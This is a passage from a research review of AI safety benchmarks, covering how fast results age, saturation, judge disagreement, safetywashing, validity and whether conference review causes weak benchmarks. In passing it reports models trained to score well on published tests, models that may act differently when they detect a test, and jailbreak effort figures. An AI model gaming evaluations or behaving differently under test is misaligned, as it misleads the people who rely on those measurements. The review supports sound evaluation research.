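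Effort also varied with the kind of harm. Davies reported five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A single success rate across all topics could hide that difference. These results are a year old and describe companies' deployed systems, so they are not direct evidence about defences in academic papers.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, applied a similar idea in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its July ranking estimates what it would cost to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, which makes them easier to compare. Comparisons over time are harder because testers learn new techniques and get better tools. If breaking a model took seven hours last year and takes three today, the testers may have improved while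 the model stayed the same.

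## How quickly published results go out of date

A benchmark result can go out of date even if nobody invents a new attack. Developers may replace the models that were tested. The benchmark may become saturated and no longer separate most current models. Its code may also stop running, as Chu and colleagues found with some of the benchmarks they tried.

If a benchmark's code still works, anyone can update an old results table by testing newer models. This does not help when the benchmark is saturated, because newer models would only add more scores near the limit.

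### The age of the tested models

The best figures on model age come from outside AI safety. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated general-purpose language models, counting a preprint and its later journal version separately. The median time from the release of a publication's newest identifiable model to the publication's appearance online was 474 days, or nearly 16 months.

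| Year of publication | Median model age | Share published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 531 days | 97.0% |

A successor here is a later release from the same developer or model line. It does not have to be better at the paper's task, and the older model may still be in use. The percentages exclude the few papers whose model had no identifiable successor.

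The figures for 2023 are low partly because the models were new, since a model released in late 2022 could not be very old in a 2023 paper. Between 2025 and 2026 the median age fell slightly, but the share of papers testing a model that had a successor rose. We would expect this if developers were releasing models more often, because more releases would then fall within the same delay.

### Why faster peer review would not solve most of this

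If peer review were the main cause of the delay, most papers would test models that were current when the journal received the paper but outdated by publication. Gabashvili was able to check this for 538 journal articles that had a usable date of receipt and tested a model with an identifiable successor.

By publication, the model in 494 of the articles (91.8%) had a successor. In 398 of those 494 (80.6%), the model already had one on the day the journal received the article. Publishing every article on the day it was received would have lowered the share with an outdated model only from 91.8% to 74.0%.

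The median model was 299 days old when the journal received the article, and the median time from receipt to publication was 137 days. NeurIPS takes about that long to reach its decisions.

However, a journal records only the date on which it received the paper. If another journal spent five months reviewing and rejecting the paper first, those months count as time before receipt. Some of the 80.6% may therefore be due to peer review, but it is impossible to tell how much from the dates. Only about a third of the journal articles had a date of receipt.

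Slow human evaluation is another possible cause. The median model age at journal receipt or preprint posting was 314.5 days for studies that relied on human judges and 261 days for those that relied on automated ones. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. However, Gabashvili could identify the type of judge in only 40% of cases, and just 60 studies used human judges alone, so a real delay of a few months could easily have gone undetected.

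### How far behind the best models

A model's age in days does not show how much weaker it is than the best one available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure this gap for 18,574 records of papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields.

They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The scale gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Only differences between scores have a meaning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, for example, so they are 7.9 points apart. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor calculated:

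gap = ECI of the best public model on the day of testing − ECI of the paper's main model

A paper's main model was normally the highest-scoring one tested. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers where it could be calculated, about 1.3 times the gap between those two Claude models.

This calculation needs the date of testing, and most papers do not give one. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text the researchers could search for a date, only 18.4% stated it. For the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other delays:

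| Date of testing | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the day of publication | 14.84 points |
| Assumed to be 180 days before publication | 10.45 points |
| Assumed to be 365 days before publication | 3.83 points |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 points |

The first three rows use a stated date where one exists. An earlier date makes the gap smaller because the best model available then was weaker. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the assumed date, but the gap stays above zero in every case and widened from year to year under every delay tested.

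The assumption also affects which stage of the work seems most responsible for outdated results. A gap of 10 points would mean researchers were already using outdated or cheaper models when they ran their tests. A gap of 3.5 points would mean they started with fairly current models, and much of the ageing happened later, while they analysed the results, wrote the paper and waited for reviewers.

The 3.52 figure is close to the result for a one-year delay, so 180 days may be an underestimate. But papers that state a date may be unusual. In medicine 28% of papers gave one, compared with 5% in coding, and authors who record the date may take more care to choose a recent model. Gabashvili's study can't resolve this because it has dates for release, receipt and publication, but not for testing.

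### When an old result is still valid

A result can stay true after the model it tested becomes outdated. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) separates the age of the model from what he calls "claim currency", the extent to which the evidence still supports the conclusion. For example, newer models can make it false that language models score 68%, but not that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024.

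Iacono audited 40 papers and other records from July 2025 to July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old, and 35 of the 40 included a model family that already had a successor. Only seven identified a model version precisely, and only three clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor. He chose the records for variety, so these counts do not describe the whole field, and he coded them himself with help from an AI system.

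Iacono expects claims about current rankings, capabilities and refusals to go out of date quickly, and findings about how people or institutions use AI to last longer. Patterns of error fall in between. This distinction does not depend on the sample.

Some findings in safety benchmark papers go out of date faster than others. JailbreakBench found that one attack succeeded against Llama-2 on 90% of requests. That is still a valid result about Llama-2, but the paper's ranking of four old models is of little use to someone choosing a chatbot now. Souly and colleagues found that keyword matching exaggerates how often attacks succeed. This finding may last longer, because a newer model can also give a useless answer that contains no refusal phrase.

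Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts contain conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. This makes the results seem to apply to systems that did not yet exist.

### Model age in three safety benchmarks

These three studies bear only indirectly on safety benchmarks. Of the 1,845 publications in Gabashvili's study, about 88% are journal articles, 77% concern health, and only 77 are conference papers. The papers in *Frontier Lag* also come mostly from applied fields, with medicine the largest of the five named. In Iacono's audit, 25 of the 40 records are journal articles.

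Three well-known safety benchmarks allow a more direct check, though the sample is very small. The table counts whole calendar months from the release of the newest model to each date, so a figure may be off by almost a month.

| Benchmark | Newest model and its release | Age at preprint | Age at acceptance | Age at conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (ICML 2024) | Gemini Pro, December 2023 | 2 months | 5 months | 7 months |
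| JailbreakBench (NeurIPS 2024) | A version of GPT-4, January 2024 | 2 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| OR-Bench (ICML 2025) | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Under 1 month | 12 months | 14 months |

The OR-Bench row uses the 26 models in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data. If *OR-Bench* added newer models before publication, the two later ages would be lower.

All three teams tested very recent models. Model age was two months or less in their preprints, compared with a median of about seven months (218 days) in the preprints Gabashvili studied. Most of the models' ageing came between the preprint and the conference, the reverse of the pattern in journals. OpenAI released GPT-4o four months before NeurIPS accepted JailbreakBench, so even the newest model in the benchmark had been overtaken by then.

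Conference review accounts for some, but not necessarily all, of those months. A team may post a preprint well before the next deadline, or submit to more than one conference before one accepts its paper. The results were public throughout, so the delay mattered mainly to readers who waited for the published version. All three are successful benchmarks by active teams, so other safety papers may start with older models.

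### Evidence that safety tests are saturated

Adding newer models can keep a results table current only if the benchmark still separates them. There is little evidence on whether SORRY-Bench does. Xie and colleagues released 7,200 human-labelled responses from 31 models. In this sample, 8 models either refused every time or complied every time, so the data cannot show exactly how strongly those models tend to refuse. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, a collection of benchmark responses, marks SORRY-Bench as saturated.

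The sample of SORRY-Bench responses covers less than 3% of the possible combinations of model, request and wording. A model that refused every request in the sample might still comply with others. The responses also date from 2024, when the benchmark's full results showed large differences between models. These 2024 data do not establish whether the benchmark can distinguish between the models of late 2026.

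Part of the difficulty is deciding which models a test has to separate. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, look only at the best ones. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test with n items:

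SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE roughly measures the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. The formula uses √n instead of n so that very large tests do not dominate the results. An index near 1 means the top five models are too close to separate, and the researchers treat 0.7 or more as high.

Suppose a safety test has 100 requests, and the best model refuses 98% of them while the fifth best refuses 94%. SE is then about 0.087 and the saturation index is 0.81, so the test counts as highly saturated. With 10,000 requests and the same scores, the index falls to 0.12. Many safety benchmarks have only a few hundred requests, so they can stop being useful for ranking the best models while some of those models still fail noticeably more often than others.

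Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 language-model benchmarks, mostly general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and found high or very high saturation in 29. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the formula works. Of the tests over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they considered all the factors together.

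They also found no sign that keeping test items private prevents saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to rule out a benefit.

Another weakness of the index for safety research is that it depends on how close the scores are to one another, not on how high they are. If five models all refused about half of the harmful requests, the index would be close to 1 even though none was safe. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

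### The one test that still had room

The clearest evidence on safety tests comes from HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that runs the same tests on many models. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed results for 81 models on four of its tests. A response passed only if two AI judges both gave it a perfect safety score. Average pass rates were between 92% and 94% on SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful requests from XSTest, but 67% on HarmBench.

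Stanford AIMS Lab nevertheless marks HarmBench as saturated too, based on responses from the same release. Its page gives no threshold for the label. One possible explanation for the disagreement is that the best models score close together while the full group of 81 does not. Stewart and colleagues also used a strict pass rule, which would lower the pass rate. HELM sends HarmBench's requests to the models without the original benchmark's attacks, so neither verdict applies to HarmBench as its creators designed it.

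Stewart and colleagues then asked whether the remaining differences in HarmBench results reflect a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. If they do, one number per model, combined with the difficulty of each request, should be enough to predict which requests the model will pass. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best version with one number per model had an error score of 0.322, while a version with three numbers had an error score of 0.258. The three numbers covered direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

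The copyright requests, about a quarter of the test, stood out most. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised that text in training. A model could therefore get a better HarmBench score because it memorised fewer song lyrics, without being any more likely to refuse a request about weapons. Separate numbers still predicted slightly better after the researchers removed the copyright requests, so copyright is only part of the explanation.

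### Saturation caused by the judge

The judge can also cause scores to bunch together. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) took prompts from several safety benchmarks and scored the responses with each benchmark's own judge and with judges from the others. On ForbiddenQuestions, the benchmark's own judge counted 97.4% of responses as unsafe, which left almost no room for models to differ. On the same prompts, StrongREJECT's judge counted about 45% as unsafe, and JailbreakBench's counted 12%.

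Changing the judge might make a saturated test useful again without new prompts, but a team would still need human labels to find out which judge was right.

A saturated test can also become useful again when someone trains a new kind of model. In *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents trained language models on a task whose instructions did not mention safety. Three of the resulting models refused only 54%, 63% and 64% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, while a comparison model from NVIDIA refused 99%. A test that can no longer rank the best models can therefore still be worth running, because it may reveal that a developer has neglected safety training.

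### Real progress or training to the test

Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation, meaning scores near a test's limit, may show that models have mastered an ability if the test is valid and the ability is clearly defined. SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as suicide and violence. If nearly every model refuses them, developers have probably fixed an obvious problem, but this is little evidence of how models handle disguised requests.

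The same scores could also come from training on the published prompts or on close copies of them. To tell the difference, researchers could write new requests on the same topics and keep them private until they have tested the models. They would also need an older model that its developer finished training before the original prompts came out, to check whether the new requests are simply harder. Here is an invented example:

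| Model | Refuses published requests | Refuses new requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, trained before publication | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| New model, if the progress is real | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| New model, if it was trained to the test | 98% | 70% | 28 points |

Harder requests cannot explain about 26 of the 28 points in the last row. That model still refuses more of the new requests than the older model does, so some of its improvement is real. With only 100 requests in each set, a difference of a few points would mean little, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

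Testing models on new harmful requests would not reveal which ones refuse too much. In the OR-Bench data, half of the 300 prompts are harmful and half only seem sensitive, so a model that refused everything would score 0.50. Claude 2.1 and the largest Llama-2 model both scored 0.50. *RSI Arena* similarly found that the model with the lowest measured risk on the FORTRESS test refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA's model.

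Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, a problem that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues raise in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Newly written requests would not solve this unless they resembled ordinary conversations.

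## Whether conference review causes the weaknesses

Many benchmarks with weak judges, inherited prompts or old target models have passed conference review. This shows that review fails to catch such weaknesses, but not that it causes them. Review would be a cause only if it left benchmarks worse than they would have been without it.

Conference review could cause the weaknesses in several ways. Reviewers may ask for the wrong changes, a track's rules may favour fixed public prompts, and authors may build whatever they expect reviewers to like. An audit of finished benchmarks can reveal the weaknesses but not which of these causes produced them.

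### What audits find in finished benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) audited 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters*. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers to 522, which 29 experts then checked. The experts answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark they kept.

| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
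| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (of papers that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Took at least some test items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |

These percentages are approximate, because two experts who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Only 8.1% of the benchmarks, or about 36, concerned alignment, the category closest to safety. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested concept in that category.

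Every paper in the audit had passed review, so reviewers evidently accept benchmarks without statistical tests. But the audit has no comparison group, because it left out benchmarks that industry laboratories released without peer review. Those might have been just as weak.

An earlier audit, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), found similar gaps. It scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 people who build or use benchmarks. Fourteen reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty, and 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test published at ICLR, had the lowest overall score.

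*BetterBench* can't be used to judge peer review, because it counts acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue as a mark of quality. It also doesn't assess whether a benchmark measures what it should, which Reuel and colleagues say would need experts in each subject.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the European Commission, reviews about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and sorts the problems into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak validity, commercial pressure and gaming. The review selected publications for their criticism, so it shows which problems researchers have noticed but not how common those problems are.

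Eriksson and colleagues describe "peer-washing", in which researchers keep using a flawed dataset because respected papers have used it, and each new use adds to its authority. They also cite a finding that seems to point the opposite way, that most influential benchmarks came out as preprints without rigorous peer review. Reviewers can therefore help to keep a benchmark in use even if none of them reviewed it when it was new.

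### Safety scores that mostly track general ability

Some safety benchmarks have a less visible problem, which is that a model can score better on them just by becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions.
2. They put all the tests on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
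3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This gave each model one capability score, and the combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each safety score. It is 100% if both put the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are exactly opposite.

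If Bᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on test j, and wⱼ is the weight of that test, then:

capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ Bᵢⱼ

The share of the variation in safety rankings that capability does not account for is 1 minus the square of the correlation. The last column below gives this share, calculated from the published correlations.

| Test (higher scores are safer) | Correlation with capability | Variation that remains |
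|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) | 82.2% | 32% |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 81.2% | 34% |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7% | 38% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | −37.3% | 86% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | 90% |
| HarmBench with GCG | −28.4% | 92% |
| WMDP (knowledge useful for biological weapons) | −87.5% | 23% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. The researchers warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary progress on such benchmarks as progress on safety.

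Jailbreak tests avoid this problem, but that does not make them valid. The remaining variation includes chance, judge errors and quirks of the prompts as well as real differences in safety. A benchmark with random scores would also have a correlation near zero, and Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not establish quality. The estimates are also uncertain because there are only 26 models. If the models were independent, the 95% interval for GCG would run from about −60% to 12%.

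A better check is whether different tests of the same property agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that each test has its own errors, so what several tests have in common is better evidence of the property than any one score. Tests of different properties should have less in common.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and compared how they ranked the models. Tests of refusal often agreed weakly with one another, and so did tests of bias. Some correlations were close to zero or negative.

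How a benchmark was scored could matter more than its subject. Desai and colleagues estimated how well a shared concept and a shared scoring format each predicted similar rankings for tests of refusal, reasoning and comprehension. The coefficient was 0.138 for concept and 0.275 for format. When they classified format only by whether a test used a language-model judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

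They also found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only bias test reported in recent commercial model releases. Tests of over-refusal, or needless refusal, were more consistent with one another, and OR-Bench clearly belonged among them. Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests.

Two good tests can agree only weakly if they measure separate tendencies, as refusing to help with fraud and refusing to write hate speech may be. Desai and colleagues therefore do not treat weak agreement as evidence that a test is poorly constructed.

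Reviewers could use both methods. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and authors who have tested well-known models could calculate it during a rebuttal. Neither study examined whether reviewers ask for such checks or discourage them.

### Whether the weaknesses appear only after review

If review caused a weakness, we might expect the first preprint to be free of it. JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench mostly don't fit that pattern. JailbreakBench had its weakest judge and attacks in the first preprint, and SORRY-Bench changed little.

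The age of the target models is an exception. In three well-known safety benchmarks, models that were almost new when the preprints came out were at least seven months old by the time of the conference, partly because of review.

Comparing versions of a paper cannot show what a team did in anticipation of review. Suppose a team would prefer to write new requests but uses AdvBench because it expects reviewers to demand a comparison. AdvBench would then appear in the first preprint, which would wrongly suggest that reviewers had no influence on the choice. This method can also miss good effects of review, such as when a team collects human labels early because it expects a reviewer to ask for them.

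### Whether tests made outside conferences avoid them

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it. Each has a severity from 0 to 1 and an initial likelihood of 1, and its risk is the product of the two. Benchmarks earn points for precautions that reduce the risk.

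For instance, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood of tuning by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points.

BenchRisk converts the points into scores from 0 to 100 in five areas, including longevity, which is how long the benchmark is likely to stay useful. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

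| Benchmark | How it appeared | Average of all five areas | Longevity | Average without longevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Consortium release | 74 | 75 | 74 |
| Its predecessor, version 0.5 | Consortium release | 41 | 21 | 46 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | Conference paper | 51 | 4 | 63 |
| BBQ (social bias) | Conference paper | 49 | 0 | 61 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | Conference paper | 40 | 11 | 47 |
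| HumanEval (coding) | Company preprint | 49 | 6 | 60 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Company preprint | 31 | 5 | 38 |
| Anthropic's red-team data | Company preprint | 30 | 5 | 36 |

The company preprints do no better than the conference papers, so avoiding conference review evidently doesn't guarantee a strong benchmark. MLCommons' version 0.5 also scored about as well as a typical conference benchmark. The consortium then improved its benchmark a great deal without conference review, which suggests that money, staff and a clear purpose can matter more than how a benchmark is published.

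AILuminate's lead over WinoGrande shrinks from 23 points to 11 when longevity is left out of the score. McGregor and colleagues attribute most benchmarks' low longevity to their authors' goals, because academics are strongly encouraged to publish their data, including by the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track. This is the best evidence that conferences contribute to a weakness, but it concerns their rules rather than their reviewers. Public data also lets other researchers find mistakes, as they did with AdvBench.

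The scores warrant some caution. People who worked on AILuminate, BBQ and version 0.5 also helped write BenchRisk. BenchRisk counts precautions and does not measure how often a benchmark misleads anyone. When five people scored BBQ separately, their agreement was only moderate (0.53).

Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) released *ClearHarm*, a much smaller project, through a FAR.AI blog post. They objected that earlier tests include requests a model might reasonably answer. For example, a request for a bot that posts hate speech overlaps with a legitimate request for a bot that posts automatically. *ClearHarm* is limited to weapons and malicious code, where almost everyone agrees that a model should refuse.

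This improves what the test covers, and no reviewer had to approve it. But the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the 179 requests, and Hollinsworth and colleagues reported no human validation, no judge and no figures to support their claim that the test was harder for attackers. A conference reviewer would probably have asked for all three.

Government testers and AI companies use other methods. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how long its testers took to break companies' safeguards. Companies describe their own testing in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. The four who worked in industry said their companies relied on attacks by testers, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks.

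| Test | Purpose | What is secret | Upkeep | Judge and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Help companies decide what to deploy | Prompts and judge | Regular releases | A private language-model judge, plus studies of how users read the scores |
| UK AI Security Institute | Find out how hard safeguards are to break | Details of successful attacks | Testers adapt to each system | Expert testers, whose work outsiders cannot easily repeat |
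| Companies' internal tests | Inform decisions about their own products | Most prompts and user data | Continuous | Varies, with little outside scrutiny |
| ClearHarm | Compare attacks on clearly dangerous requests | Nothing | Left largely to others | None reported |

All of these organisations have pressures of their own. MLCommons says AILuminate should help businesses deploy reliable systems, so MLCommons has a reason to produce scores they find useful. The UK institute depends partly on companies' cooperation. A company that tests its own model has an interest in a good result, and one developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign.

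These tests are not fully separate from academic ones. Reuel and colleagues noted in 2024 that Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, included MMLU, even though MMLU had the lowest score in their audit. Companies also report scores on BBQ. A weakness in a conference benchmark can therefore appear in a government or company test that no conference reviewed.

### Whether different conference rules produce different benchmarks

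If review shapes benchmarks, conferences with different rules should publish different kinds of benchmarks. No good study appears to have tested this for safety benchmarks. Bean and colleagues collected papers from six conferences, but their main results combine all six.

The data on the 445 benchmarks would reveal only large differences between conferences. If the benchmarks were spread evenly across the six conferences, each would have about 74. For a practice that half of papers follow, the difference between two conferences would then have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The roughly 36 alignment benchmarks would leave about six per conference, which is far too few for a comparison.

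A change in one conference's rules offers a better opportunity. In 2026 NeurIPS began asking benchmark authors to state which claims their evaluation supports. Researchers could compare the change at NeurIPS with the change over the same period at a conference that kept its rules:

effect of the rule = (NeurIPS after − NeurIPS before) − (other conference after − other conference before)

If the share of papers with a clear statement of limits rose from 50% to 70% at NeurIPS and from 52% to 60% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 12 points. That estimate could still be wrong, because NeurIPS also renamed and widened the track that year, which may have attracted different authors. Stating limits also does not make the judge more accurate.

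### Other explanations

Good measurement takes a lot of work. One of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed built a mental-health benchmark and needed several training sessions, group discussions and rounds of labelling before his experts agreed well enough. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The others cited the cost or a lack of incentive, and one had dropped his plans to update because he could not tell whether anyone used the benchmark. The interviews focused on validity and maintenance rather than peer review, and the sample was very small and recruited mostly through personal contacts and social media.

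Academic benchmarks do get some upkeep. Chu and colleagues found that benchmark authors maintained their code nearly twice as often, on average, as other safety-paper authors. But repairing code is much cheaper than collecting new expert labels.

Researchers also lack a settled theory of harm. In the mental-health project, even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Another developer thought such disagreement was useful information and wanted benchmarks to represent the range of views, since people in different countries may see different stereotypes as harmful. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that current benchmarks do not estimate how likely real hazards are. A reviewer can point out an unclear definition, but experts have disputed these questions for years, and a two-week rebuttal will not settle them. The lack of a settled theory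 could explain why tests of the same concept agree so weakly, whoever publishes them.

Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests. One interviewee gives each of his datasets an expected expiry date for this reason. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model the problem mathematically, assuming that society cares about performance on a full set of tasks but an evaluator knows only some of them. If the evaluator announces a fixed test, a developer who wants a high score has no reason to improve on anything else. They prove that no fixed, published test can guarantee the best result for society.

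Keeping the test random and private helps, because the developer has to prepare for tasks that might appear. But each round reveals some tasks. If the evaluator reveals k tasks per round for t rounds, and the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter, the loss to society is at most:

4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

Here |F| is the number of tasks and B is the largest possible gap between two models on any one task. With 1,000 tasks and ten revealed per round, the limit after ten rounds is about 36% of B. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula stops being informative once the number of tasks revealed reaches a third of the total, which takes about 33 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes scores noisier. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep adding new kinds of tasks.

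This model does not include conferences, so a company or government that published a fixed test would face the same problem, although conferences that reward public data make such tests more common.

Funding may also contribute to the weaknesses. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers describe work on general capability as safety research to win grants, and that companies do so for public relations. They offer no data on how often this happens. Researchers could test whether funding has an effect by comparing benchmarks that have similar topics and budgets but different kinds of funding.

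These explanations can all be true at once, and review may worsen some of the problems they describe. If human labels are expensive and testing more target models satisfies reviewers, authors have less reason to pay for labels.

### The case that review improves benchmarks

Authors who expect a sceptical reviewer have more reason to do work they might otherwise skip, such as checking a benchmark's judge. Souly and colleagues checked StrongREJECT, a conference benchmark, against human ratings, while ClearHarm was released with no reported human ratings. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Hollinsworth and colleagues offered ClearHarm only as a starting point.

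Conferences also make authors show their work. NeurIPS requires authors to give reviewers access to their data, and published reviews let outsiders see which objections the authors answered. Companies' internal tests may be more up to date, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether the judges scoring them are accurate.

Rejecting benchmarks raises the average quality of those a conference publishes if the rejected ones are worse on average, even if review doesn't improve any individual paper. This benefit may be modest because committees often disagree and authors can still publish a rejected benchmark as a preprint.

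The present evidence suggests that conference review does little to screen out poor measurement but is probably not its main cause, since most of the weaknesses also appear in tests that never went through review. The case that conferences contribute is strongest for public, fixed prompts, which their rules encourage, and for the reuse of old baselines, which reviewers may reinforce, though the reviewers' influence is still an inference.

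### An experiment that could settle it

Conference organisers could randomly assign half of the benchmark papers to be reviewed with the usual form. Reviewers of the other half would also have to answer specific questions, such as whether people had checked the judge on each type of attack and whether the score merely tracked general capability. Each reviewer should use only one form, since someone who had seen the extra questions might start asking them about every paper.

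To avoid survivorship bias, the researchers would need the submitted and revised versions of every paper, including rejected ones. People who did not know which form the reviewers had used would then assess both versions.

For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about this many papers:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the instructions raised the use of statistical tests from 16% to 26%, detecting the increase would take about 256 papers per group, or somewhat more because each reviewer handles several papers. The NeurIPS track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, so one year would be enough for benchmarks in general. Safety benchmarks alone would probably take several years or several conferences, since Röttger and colleagues found only 59 new safety datasets across all outlets in 2024.

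Counting statistical tests would not show whether the benchmarks measured safety any better, so for safety benchmarks the researchers could also have people label 300 responses from each one and compare the labels with the judge's decisions. This would take 7.5 hours per benchmark, or 3,840 hours for 512 benchmarks. That is a lot for one research group, but a large conference or a public funder could fund it.

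This experiment would test whether better instructions help, but not whether ordinary review does harm. To test that, a journal or rolling-review service could send reviews to a random half of authors immediately and to the rest four weeks later. Both groups would submit a revised version just before the second group received its reviews. They would have had the same time to work, so any systematic difference would come from the reviews. If the group with reviews added more target models but had less accurate judges than the other group, that would be direct evidence that review makes benchmarks worse.

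Neither design would measure what authors do before they submit. To do that, organisers could ask teams to register their plans before building anything, and tell a random half that reviewers would give more weight to human validation than to the number of models tested. If those teams then built better judges than the other half, it would show that authors respond to what they expect reviewers to reward.
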